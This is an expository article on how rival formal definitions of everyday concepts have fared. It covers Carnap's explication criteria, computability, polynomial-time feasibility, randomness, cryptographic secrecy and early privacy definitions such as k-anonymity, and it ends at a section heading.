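# How competing formal definitions of fuzzy concepts have fared in AI and related fields

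## What is a formal definition of an everyday concept, and how can it be wrong?

A formal definition of an everyday concept is a mathematical or logical condition proposed as a precise version of a notion people already use loosely, such as privacy, fairness, causation or explanation. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers write such definitions because nobody can program a computer to protect privacy, or prove that a lending rule is fair, without first deciding exactly what "private" or "fair" means. Different groups often choose different definitions, so the same database can count as private under one and not under another.

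An older and simpler case shows what is involved. "Fish" once meant, roughly, any animal that lives in water, so whales and seals were fish. Zoologists replaced that notion with a narrower one: animals that live in water, are cold-blooded vertebrates and have gills throughout life. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) used this example in 1950 and called the zoologists' concept "Piscis" to keep the two apart. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, gives Carnap's reason for preferring it. Animals that merely live in water have little else in common, while the animals that meet all the conditions share many further properties, so zoologists can state more general truths about them. (Zoologists today would appeal to ancestry instead, as Justus notes.)

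Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. He called the vague concept, which is the intended one, the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum. The explicatum is a formal definition when someone writes it as a mathematical or logical condition.

A whale is a fish in the old sense but not a Piscis, so it is a false negative of the definition, a case of the intended concept that the definition leaves out. A false positive is a case that satisfies the definition but isn't an instance of the intended concept. The whale would be a false positive if someone today defined "fish" as "animal that lives in water", because ordinary speech has since adopted the zoologists' usage, as Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. A counterexample is any particular case, real or imagined, that a critic offers as a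 false positive or false negative. Since the whale can be either, a critic who cites it has to say which concept of fish the definition was supposed to match.

### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap thought that an explication could be more or less satisfactory than another, but not correct or incorrect, because the intended concept is vague and there is no exact fact for the formula to match. He compared proposals by four criteria: similarity to the intended concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

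Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Carnap allowed "considerable differences", such as the one over whales, but a new concept can still differ too much from the old one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it fails the similarity requirement because being intelligent has nothing to do with running fast.

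To be exact, a definition must give explicit rules for applying the concept, in terms that connect it with the rest of a science. Chen's example of a definition that fails this test is a dictionary entry that explains intelligence partly as the ability to "understand and learn well". "Understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence", and learning well may mean different things for a person and a machine.

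To be fruitful, a concept must help people state many general truths, which are empirical laws for a concept like temperature and theorems for a concept of logic. Simplicity concerns the form of the definition and of the laws that use it. Carnap used simplicity only to choose between proposals that do about equally well on the other criteria.

Fruitfulness seems to be the most important criterion. Brun observes that Piscis need not be any less vague than "fish"; its advantage is that it groups the animals better. If so, Carnap's favourite example does not meet his own demand for greater exactness. Brun therefore relaxes the demand, requiring that the new concept be no vaguer than the old, unambiguous and free of contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists other unresolved questions. Carnap did not settle in what respects the two concepts must be similar, or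 how to count general truths when anyone can turn one law into endless trivial variants. Philosophers still disagree about how to weigh the criteria against each other, and about Peter Strawson's objection that replacing a concept merely changes the subject. Brun advises deciding first what the definition is for.

### Four jobs for a formula

One job of a definition is to describe how people use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that any mismatch with usage is an objection to a definition of this kind. A definition that fits every actual case may still fail in a possible one, so philosophers who want to rule out both kinds of counterexample spend much of their time on invented cases.

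A formal definition may instead replace the everyday concept for scientific purposes. Botanists define "berry" so that it includes bananas and aubergines but excludes strawberries, which would be badly wrong as a description of how English speakers use the word. Brun says that the botanists' concept does not suit cooks and does not need to. Astronomers similarly departed from everyday usage in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets, and it gave astronomers a rule for classifying newly discovered bodies.

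Other formulas are measures, which assign a number to something that nobody can observe directly, such as a pupil's ability. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) urge people who build them to state and test the assumptions that link the concept to the number, since an exact number may track something other than the concept it is named for.

Finally, a formula may set a target or a legal rule. Many laws count a person as an adult from the age of 18, though nobody supposes that people mature overnight. Legal definitions can differ much more than this from ordinary speech. California's Endangered Species Act protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant". The list doesn't mention insects, but the state's legislature had defined "fish" to include invertebrates. Stanford Law School's *Native Bumblebees Become First Insects Protected Under the California Endangered Species Act* (2022)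 reports that a state appeals court therefore held unanimously in 2022 that the act can protect four species of bumblebee. Bumblebees are a clear false positive for a definition of "fish", which would be reason to reject it in zoology, but the definition is still useful in a statute for conserving wildlife.

The usual formal definition of obesity, a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, has a fault that is harmless in one use and serious in another. BMI is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, so a man 1.80 metres tall who weighs 100 kilograms has a BMI of 30.9 whether the weight is fat or muscle. *Clinical evaluation and treatment of obesity in women across selected life stages* gives the standard counterexamples: a bodybuilder with little internal fat whom the formula counts as obese, and a woman with excess fat around the waist whom it misses. Such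 cases may hardly affect the results of a population survey, but in a clinic each one is a wrong judgement about a patient.

Few people are like the bodybuilder, whose muscle alone gives him an obese BMI. *Preclinical and clinical obesity* reports that, for almost all adults with a BMI in the obese range, at least one other body measurement agreed, both in a United States survey and in a European one. BMI causes more trouble when doctors or insurers treat it as a measure of illness. A patient with a BMI of 37 may have no complications, while another at 28 already has severe metabolic disease. *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025), the report of a commission of 58 experts, therefore recommends BMI for screening and for estimating risk across populations, but advises against using it to measure one person's health. It recommends basing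 a diagnosis of illness on signs that excess fat is already impairing the patient's organs or daily activities. The definition affects who gets treatment, because insurers commonly pay for obesity treatment only if the patient also has some other disease, which excludes people whom obesity alone has made ill.

### Four ways to go wrong

The most familiar fault is that the formula covers the wrong cases. BMI classifies some muscular people as obese and misses some people with hidden fat. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because reducing one increases the other.

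A formula may also capture only one of a word's several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts how Carnap ran into this problem with the word "confirmed". When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they sometimes mean that H is now probably true, so that the probability of H given E exceeds some threshold t, written P(H | E) > t. At other times they mean that E has made H more probable than it was before, or P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose that a disease affects one person in 1,000 and that a positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to one in 50. The test has confirmed the disease in the second sense, but the patient is still very probably healthy.

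Confusing the two meanings of "confirms", "adds support to" and "makes probably true", leads to absurd conclusions. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel noticed that some plausible principles about confirmation jointly imply that every statement confirms every other. For example, suppose it rained in Paris on Monday. This confirms the claim that it rained in Paris on Monday and the Moon is made of cheese, since half of the claim has turned out true. If evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever follows from it, then the rain confirms that the Moon is made of cheese. The first step is guaranteed only if "confirms" means "adds support to", and the second only if it means "makes probably true". Carnap blurred this distinction in parts of his 1950 book and drew it explicitly in the preface to the second edition. Jacobs and Wallach think disputes over fairness formulas arise in a similar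 way, because the formulas' advocates hold different views of what fairness is.

Other formulas give results that depend on an unstated modelling choice. *Explicational statistics* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a "typical" age, which statisticians commonly replace with the mean. The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the observations. If plain distance is used instead, the answer is the median. For five people aged 20, 22, 24, 26 and 88, the mean is 36 and the median is 24, but someone who reads only that the typical age is 36 can't tell that the figure depends on a choice of distance.

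Whether a formal definition fits the everyday concept can also depend on a less obvious choice, such as how the input is written. Computer scientists usually call a computation feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Most people would call it feasible to work out the nth number, since this takes only repeated addition. But Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) point out in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* that the computation counts as infeasible under the normal convention of writing n in binary. One million takes 20 binary digits to write, while the millionth Fibonacci number takes about 694,000. In general, the length of the answer grows exponentially with the length of the input, so just writing the answer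 down takes too many steps. If n is written as a row of n strokes instead, the same additions count as feasible.

A definition can also capture a concept well and still be impossible to check in practice. Justus's example is the stability of an ecological community, such as the plants of a meadow. One definition comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Let x(t) list the abundance of each species at time t, and let x* be the community's equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that, whenever the community starts within δ of x*, it stays within ε of x* at all later times. This definition captures well the idea that small disturbances have small effects, and it gives ecologists theorems they can use. But to check what happens at all later times, they would have to watch the meadow indefinitely, unless they had an accurate mathematical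 model of it, and such models are rare.

In 1999 the ecologist David Tilman proposed a formula for stability that field workers can calculate from their records. It divides a community's average total biomass by the standard deviation of that total, so less fluctuation means more stability. But the result describes only the years of the study, so a meadow may score well just because it happened to escape drought in those years.

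### What it means for a definition to fare well

Nobody can strictly prove that a formula matches an everyday notion, because the notion itself is not formal. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) makes this point and describes two arguments that come close to a proof. One shows that several separate attempts to define the notion are equivalent. The other derives the formula from principles that the intended concept should obey. An argument of the first kind supports the formal definition of computability, the notion of what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Ladha and colleagues call it a rare and unusually successful explication.

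Formal definitions of privacy, fairness, causation and explanation have run into more trouble, and we can learn more from them about how definitions fail. For each concept, researchers have proposed rival formulas that are exact enough to compare, and critics have published counterexamples. Government agencies and companies have also used some of the formulas, which provides evidence that argument alone could not. Definitions of harm, deception and general intelligence are at an earlier stage. The choice among formulas may matter more as AI improves. Zhao argues that as AI makes precisely stated problems easier to solve, deciding what to state becomes the more valuable part of the work.

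Agreement among researchers is the most obvious sign that a definition has fared well, but it is weak evidence on its own, because people may keep using a formula they know is faulty when law, software or habit depends on it (lock-in). The evidence is stronger if the definition has also led to theorems or methods that nobody had without it. It is also stronger if capable people have tried to break the definition and failed, whether with imagined cases or, for privacy, by identifying people in supposedly anonymous data. How a definition affects people and institutions once it is in use is a separate question, which mathematics cannot settle. Evidence on that question comes from court cases, the accuracy of published statistics, and records of how decisions changed after an agency or company adopted the formula.

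## Which formal definitions did a whole field accept?

The best established formal definition of an everyday concept is the 1936 definition of computability. Computer scientists and cryptographers later built on it to define efficient computation, randomness and secrecy. Critics found counterexamples to all of these later definitions, but the field kept some of them anyway and replaced others.

### Computability

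Mathematicians call a procedure an effective method if a person can carry it out with pencil and paper, as with long division. It consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes after finitely many steps and requires no insight. In 1928 David Hilbert asked for an effective method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") is provable. The informal description would be enough to recognise such a method if someone found one. But proving that none exists means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and the description is too loose for that.

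It is easy to define "computable" too narrowly. The primitive recursive functions are those built from simple arithmetic by a restricted kind of repetition. They include addition, multiplication, powers and most other familiar functions of whole numbers. But someone could list the recipes for all of them, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define a new function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. This function isn't on the list, because it differs from each fₙ at the number n. Yet anyone can calculate g(n) by rote, by finding the nth recipe, applying it to n and adding 1. So g would be a false negative if "computable" meant "primitive recursive", and the same argument seems to work against any other definition.

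Around the start of 1934 Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, suggested that the computable functions are the lambda-definable ones, whose values someone can work out by repeated substitution in a notation Church had invented. His student Stephen Kleene had expressed a great many functions in it. Kurt Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter from Church described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. As Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, Gödel then introduced another class, the general recursive functions, whose values follow from a set of equations by fixed rules. Kleene proved that the two classes are identical. This seems to have encouraged Church to publish, but it did not persuade Gödel. Two equivalent definitions can both leave out something that a person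 could calculate. Gödel wanted an argument from generally accepted properties of calculation.

Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave an argument much closer to this, based on what people do when they calculate. A person writes symbols on paper, and Turing assumed that a tape divided into squares could replace the paper. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at once, and shift attention only a limited distance at each step. The person's next step depends on the symbols in view and on a "state of mind", and only finitely many such states matter.

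Turing argued that a simple machine could do the work of anyone subject to these limits. The machine scans one square at a time. For each state and scanned symbol, a finite table determines what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of Turing's examples has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right again, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

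Turing heard of Church's proposal while preparing the paper and added an appendix outlining a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. Gödel was now convinced, and later called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt". Church conceded in a review that Turing's version made the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident. The two definitions cover exactly the same functions, so Gödel was persuaded by Turing's argument that no method was missing.

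Turing's definition also withstands the argument based on the function g. Some machines never give an answer, and constructing g would require first removing them from the list. Turing proved that no machine can identify them all, and nobody knows a rote method for doing so either. Turing and Church used the same kind of reasoning to answer Hilbert's question, showing that no effective method decides which formulas are provable.

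That answer depends on the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, now called the Church-Turing thesis. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow a machine's table by hand. The logician Emil Post objected in 1936 that Church had disguised a working hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Mathematicians have since found much evidence for the hypothesis. Every effectively calculable function examined so far is computable by a Turing machine, and every known way of making new effective methods from old ones has a counterpart for machines. At least half a dozen other definitions, some based on idealised computer hardware and others on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, have also proved equivalent. László Kalmár argued against the thesis in 1959, but logicians still accept it.

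### Efficient computation

Turing's definition puts no limit on time or paper, so a function counts as computable even if the calculation would outlast the universe. This began to matter in the 1950s, when organisations started using computers for planning. A salesman could find the shortest tour of 20 cities by comparing every possible order, but there are about 2.4 billion billion of them (20!). In 1962 Richard Bellman published a method that stores the answers to smaller versions of the problem and takes roughly 2^n × n² steps for n cities. That is about 420 million steps for 20 cities, but each further city still more than doubles the work.

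In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed the usual definition of a feasible problem. A problem is feasible if some program solves every instance of length n in at most c × n^k steps, for fixed c and k. Such a program runs in polynomial time. Edmonds called it a "good algorithm" and found one for pairing off items when only some pairs are compatible, a problem that had seemed to require trying every combination.

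The definition has absurd false positives. A program that takes n^100 steps on an input of n symbols runs in polynomial time, but with two symbols it needs 2^100 steps, which would take a machine that performs a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. The definition also has absurd false negatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a program that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps. This isn't polynomial, yet an input of a million symbols takes two steps.

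Unlike those imaginary programs, the simplex method is widely used. George Dantzig devised it in 1947 for problems such as finding the cheapest production plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints. The permitted plans form a solid with many corners, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube in n dimensions on which it visits all 2^n corners, about a million billion for n = 50. The simplex method is therefore inefficient by the polynomial-time standard.

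This is a good objection to polynomial time as a test of algorithms, but it is weaker against polynomial time as a test of problems. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves the same problems in polynomial time, so the definition classifies them as feasible. In practice the ellipsoid method is much slower than simplex, so the definition still ranks the two algorithms in the wrong order. Computer scientists kept the definition and added another way to measure running time. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that a version of simplex takes polynomial time on average if small random errors disturb the numbers in the problem.

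Capping the exponent at, say, 3 would exclude programs like the one that takes n^100 steps, but it would also allow two efficient programs to combine into an inefficient one. This matters because programmers build programs out of other programs. Suppose that one program takes n² steps and produces an output of length n², and that a second program, which also takes the square of its input's length, then processes this output. The second stage takes n^4 steps, which exceeds the cap. Without a cap, any fixed chain of polynomial-time programs runs in polynomial time, a property mathematicians call closure.

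A cap on the exponent could also make feasibility depend on the choice of machine. An ordinary computer can fetch any stored number directly, while a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach it. A standard way of simulating the first machine on the second can cube the number of steps, turning n³ into n⁹. A problem that can be solved in polynomial time on one machine can also be solved in polynomial time on the other.

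Researchers probably would have rejected the definition, despite its closure, if algorithms that need n^100 steps had been common. When people can solve a problem in practice for all the cases they care about, it is typically because they have found a polynomial-time algorithm that runs well on real computers. One exception is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Programs often solve it quickly, although nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that handles every case. Quantum computers could also find the factors of large numbers in polynomial time, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers can do, so whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time may depend on the machine after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the definition as less well established than Turing's.

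Conjectures about which problems are hard can fail without harming the definition. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 concerned 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of conditions such as "x or y or not z" can all be true at once. It stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains how OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Computer scientists state the refutation in the same vocabulary as the hypothesis, and the new algorithm is still far from polynomial. It also has no practical use. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that it merely tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every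 input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Randomness

A fair coin produces any particular sequence of twenty results with the same probability, 2^-20, so probability can't explain why twenty heads in a row look less random than a mixed sequence of heads and tails. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed a definition of randomness for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The proportion of 1s must approach a limit, which is 1/2 for a fair coin, and it must approach the same limit in any infinite subsequence that a gambler selects by a rule that uses only the earlier terms to decide whether to bet on the next one. The alternating sequence 010101... has the right proportion of 1s, but it isn't random, because a gambler who bets on 1 at every even-numbered place always wins.

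Von Mises did not specify which rules the gambler may use. If the gambler may use any mathematical function, no sequence is random, since for every sequence some function selects only its 1s. Church suggested in 1940 that the gambler be allowed only computable rules, which gave the 1936 definition a new use. Abraham Wald had already shown that random sequences exist for any collection of rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as computer programs can.

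But Jean Ville had published a more serious counterexample in 1939. For any such collection of rules, he constructed a sequence that satisfies von Mises's conditions, but in which, at every point, at least half of the terms so far are 1s. The chance that a fair coin keeps heads at or above half in this way is about 8% over 100 tosses and 0.8% over 10,000, and it approaches zero as the tosses continue. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but denied that it was an objection, since he cared only about limiting frequencies. Most mathematicians expected a random sequence to obey the other laws of probability as well, so they thought von Mises's definition wrongly counted Ville's sequence as random.

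Adding a condition to exclude this particular sequence would still have allowed others like it. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf instead required a random sequence to pass every statistical test in a general class. Each test is a program that lists suspicious beginnings of sequences at each level m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level m, a fair coin must have a probability of at most 2^-m of producing one of the listed beginnings. A sequence fails the test if it has a listed beginning at every level, and it is random if it fails no test.

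For example, a program can catch the alternating sequence by listing, at level m, the beginnings that have a 1 at each of the first m even-numbered places. Another can catch Ville's sequence by listing the beginnings in which 0s never outnumber 1s during the first N terms, with N large enough that the probability of this is at most 2^-m. A sequence of fair coin flips has zero probability of failing any given test. Since there are only as many tests as programs, it passes all of them with probability 1.

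Other approaches led to the same class of sequences. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr showed in the early 1970s that a sequence x is random in Martin-Löf's sense exactly when its beginnings are incompressible, meaning that there is a constant c such that K(x₁...xₙ) ≥ n − c for every n. Here K is the length of the shortest program that prints the string, in a programming language where each program marks its own end. Schnorr also showed that a sequence is random in this sense exactly when no betting strategy of a certain type can win unlimited money against it.

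Schnorr nevertheless thought that Martin-Löf's definition excluded too many sequences. It relies on some betting strategies that a gambler could not follow. A computer can keep improving its estimate of the correct stake, but the gambler may never know how close the latest estimate is. Schnorr proposed weaker definitions, one of which uses only strategies with computable stakes. Some sequences are random by his definitions but not by Martin-Löf's, and mathematicians still study both types of randomness. Martin-Löf's definition is usually the default, partly because it is easier to work with. A single universal test rules out every sequence that any of his tests rules out, but there is no such test among those Schnorr preferred.

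All these definitions concern only what happens in the long run, so a random sequence remains random even if someone puts a million 0s in front of it. This limitation matters outside mathematics, because the definitions cannot determine whether a particular password is random.

### Secrecy

Cryptographers accepted a family of definitions of secrecy instead of a single one. *Formalizing Fairness*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the computer scientist Omer Reingold's remark that cryptographers found the English word "secret" could translate into many formal definitions with different meanings.

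Claude Shannon published the oldest of them, perfect secrecy, in 1949. It requires that an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message c learns nothing about the original message m:

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m), for every message m and every c that can occur.

A cipher called the one-time pad achieves this. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait", and the eavesdropper thinks an attack is 70% likely. The encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is, so after seeing it the eavesdropper still thinks an attack is 70% likely.

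Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. Each key decrypts a given ciphertext to only one message, so if there are fewer keys than messages, the eavesdropper can rule out some messages. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte of video would first have to exchange a gigabyte of key by some other secure route, and they could not use that key again. Nearly all ciphers in use have much shorter keys and so fail the definition. An eavesdropper could try every 128-bit key, but at a trillion keys a second this would take more than ten billion billion years. Most people would still say that a cipher with such a key keeps the message secret, so the cipher is a false negative of Shannon's definition.

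In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali dealt with this problem by assuming an eavesdropper with limited computing power. A cipher has semantic security if anything a polynomial-time program can work out about a message from its encrypted form, another such program could work out almost as often from the message's length alone. "Almost" means that the difference in their probabilities of success eventually becomes smaller than 1/n^k for every k, as the key length n grows. The closure of polynomial time helps here too, because a difference this small remains negligible even if the eavesdropper repeats an attack a polynomial number of times.

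This definition ruled out some ciphers that had looked safe. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the receiver can decrypt it. If the same message always encrypts to the same text, an eavesdropper who expects the answer "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words and see which one matches. A semantically secure public-key cipher must therefore use randomness, so that the same word encrypts differently each time.

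Semantic security is hard to check directly because it covers every possible fact about the message, so cryptographers usually work with a simpler condition called indistinguishability. An adversary chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one, picked at random, and tries to guess which. The cipher meets the condition if no polynomial-time adversary guesses correctly with a probability noticeably above 1/2.

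Goldwasser and Micali proved that a cipher that passes this test is semantically secure, and later work with Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan established the converse. Suppose a program can extract some fact from an encrypted message, and is then given an encrypted dummy message instead. If it does noticeably worse on the dummy, it can tell the two apart, so the cipher fails the test. If it does about equally well, it could have worked out the fact without the real message. The converse holds because an adversary who can tell which of two messages the sender encrypted has learned a fact about the message.

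The eavesdropper in these definitions cannot interact with the receiver, but real attackers often can. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on an RSA encryption format that web servers used to set up secure connections. Servers sent back an error when a decrypted message was badly formatted. An attacker who had intercepted an encrypted message could send the server many altered versions of it and note which ones caused errors. Each reply narrowed the range of possible originals, and about a million queries were enough to recover the message.

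Cryptographers had defined security against such attacks several years earlier, but many engineers thought the precaution unnecessary. In this stronger definition, the adversary plays the same guessing game but may also ask the receiver to decrypt any message except the one it is trying to guess. After Bleichenbacher's attack, this became the usual requirement for public-key encryption, and that same year the RSA standard recommended a new format, OAEP. Many web servers kept the old format with patches, and in 2017 researchers found that variants of the attack still worked on some major sites, including Facebook.

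Cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure" if they have proved that anyone who breaks it under such a definition could also solve a problem they believe to be hard. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised this practice in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. One of their examples was OAEP, whose designers had published a security proof in 1994. In 2000, Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish security against an attacker who can have other messages decrypted.

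Koblitz and Menezes also complained that a correct proof may guarantee very little in practice. Suppose a proof shows how to turn an attack that takes t steps into a way to factor large numbers in 2^60 × t steps, and the best known factoring method takes 2^80 steps for keys of the length in use. The proof then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2^20 steps, or about a million, which a laptop can perform in an instant.

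Oded Goldreich's 2006 reply, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, argued that mistakes in particular proofs, and careless claims about what they show, are no argument against defining security rigorously and proving that schemes achieve it. The history of OAEP gives some support to both sides. The error went unnoticed for years, so users had reason to be wary of the word "proof". But Shoup could find it only because the designers had made an exact claim. Other researchers then proved, under their own assumptions, that OAEP is secure when combined with RSA. Koblitz and Menezes's criticisms mostly concern how much the proofs guarantee, and cryptographers have continued to use the definitions.

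### Why these definitions lasted

In each of these cases, people who started from different ideas arrived at equivalent definitions. This shows that the definition doesn't depend on one notation, but it doesn't prove the definition right. Gödel knew that Church's functions coincided with his own and remained unconvinced. Schnorr's weaker definition of randomness also has equivalent versions in terms of tests, betting and compression, so this kind of agreement can support two rival definitions. Turing's argument was stronger because it derived the definition from the limits of a person doing a calculation. Nobody has an equally good argument that feasible computation must mean polynomial time.

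Closure helps to explain why computer scientists tolerated the faults of polynomial time as a definition of efficiency. A cap on the exponent would have excluded n^100, but then a program built from efficient programs might not have been efficient itself, and many theorems would have become false or dependent on the type of machine. Mathematicians gave up much less by dropping von Mises's definition of randomness, because Martin-Löf's excluded Ville's sequence and was also easier to use in proofs.

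An explicit adversary makes a definition easier to repair. After Bleichenbacher's attack succeeded, cryptographers could identify what the attacker had done that the older definition's eavesdropper could not, and require security against an adversary with that power. Definitions of randomness were strengthened in a similar way. Von Mises's gambler could only choose when to bet, while later definitions also let the gambler vary the stakes. But a definition of this kind covers only the adversary it describes. Someone who measures how much electricity a chip uses while decrypting may recover the key of a cipher that satisfies every definition above. Cryptographers later took the same approach to databases, which led to differential privacy.

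## Why did the first definitions of privacy fail, and what replaced them?

Hospitals, schools and statistics offices publish figures or whole tables based on their records about individuals. The first definitions of privacy for such publications failed because one was so strict that no useful statistic could satisfy it, while others accepted tables from which a reader could work out a particular person's illness. Since 2006 computer scientists have mostly preferred differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result.

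### A goal that useful statistics cannot meet

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure. As *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) quotes it, a disclosure takes place if published statistics make it possible to determine a value "more accurately than is possible without access" to them. Computer scientists later restated this as a goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes the goal as a formula. For every person i and property P,

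Pr[P(i) | M(D)] ≈ Pr[P(i)],

where D is the database and M(D) is what its owner publishes. This is almost the same as Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy, with the publication in place of the encrypted message.

Dwork (2011) gives the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, and her insurer reads the study and raises her premiums. The insurer has learned something about Mary, so the study violates the goal, even though medical studies are meant to produce such findings. Dwork points out that Mary's premiums rise whether or not her own data are in the study.

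*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proved that essentially any useful publication can reveal a secret when combined with some piece of outside information that is harmless alone. For example, if an attacker knows only that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, a table of average heights reveals her exact height.

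The proof uses the published facts as the key of a one-time pad. For example, suppose that average income in a town is equally likely to have risen or fallen, and someone tells the attacker that Alice has diabetes if and only if income rose. This hint alone doesn't change the probability that Alice has diabetes, but once the statistics office publishes the income figures, the attacker knows whether she does. Adding noise to the figures doesn't help as long as readers can still tell whether income rose. Encryption avoids this problem because the receiver has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas any reader of public statistics may be the attacker.

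Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is arguably contrived, but Mary's insurer is a realistic one. According to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), Dalenius called eliminating disclosure "not operationally feasible", so the impossible goal came more from his later readers than from him.

### k-anonymity and its repairs

In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers the employees' hospital records. It removed the names but left each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the list of voters in Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. This let Sweeney identify the governor's hospital record.

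In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity to prevent this kind of matching. The publisher decides which attributes an outsider might know, such as age and ZIP code. Together these are called the quasi-identifier. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 others. Publishers usually achieve this by replacing ages with ranges, dropping digits from ZIP codes and deleting unusual records. They often choose k = 5.

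Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give an invented example of a 4-anonymous hospital table. It has twelve patients in three groups:

| ZIP code | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130** | under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 130** | 30–39 | cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer |
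| 130** | 40 or over | cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |

Someone who knows that a 35-year-old neighbour is in the table can't tell which record is his, but can still learn that he has cancer, because all four patients in their thirties have it. This is called a homogeneity attack. The table is 4-anonymous but doesn't keep the neighbour's diagnosis private, so it is a false positive for the definition.

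Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a repair, l-diversity, in 2006. It requires each group to contain a variety of sensitive values. In one version, if p(s) is the share of the group with value s, then

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l.

The left side is the group's entropy, which is zero when everyone has the same condition and largest when all conditions are equally common. The patients in their thirties have zero entropy, so they fail for any l above 1. Each of the other two groups has entropy equivalent to 2.8 equally common conditions, so both pass for l = 2 but not for l = 3.

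Ninghui Li and colleagues showed in 2007 that a diverse group can still reveal a lot of sensitive information. If 1% of the people in a table have HIV but half of one group does, that group meets the diversity requirement for l = 2, yet a reader who learns that someone is in it can raise their estimate of that person's chance of having HIV from 1% to 50%. A group whose members have three different stomach diseases is also diverse, but it reveals that each of them has a stomach disease. Li and colleagues proposed t-closeness, which requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table.

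This repair makes the data much less useful. At t = 0, every group would have the same mix of diseases, so researchers could not learn from the table that a disease is more common among the old. Strict t-closeness therefore rules out the same kind of finding as Dalenius's goal does. Looser settings still force publishers to blur the data heavily. Using one census database and k = 10, Ganta and colleagues found that groups contained 45 people on average under k-anonymity alone, about 450 with l-diversity (l = 5) added, and nearly 1,300 with t-closeness (t = 0.4) added instead.

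### Attacks on two tables, and on one

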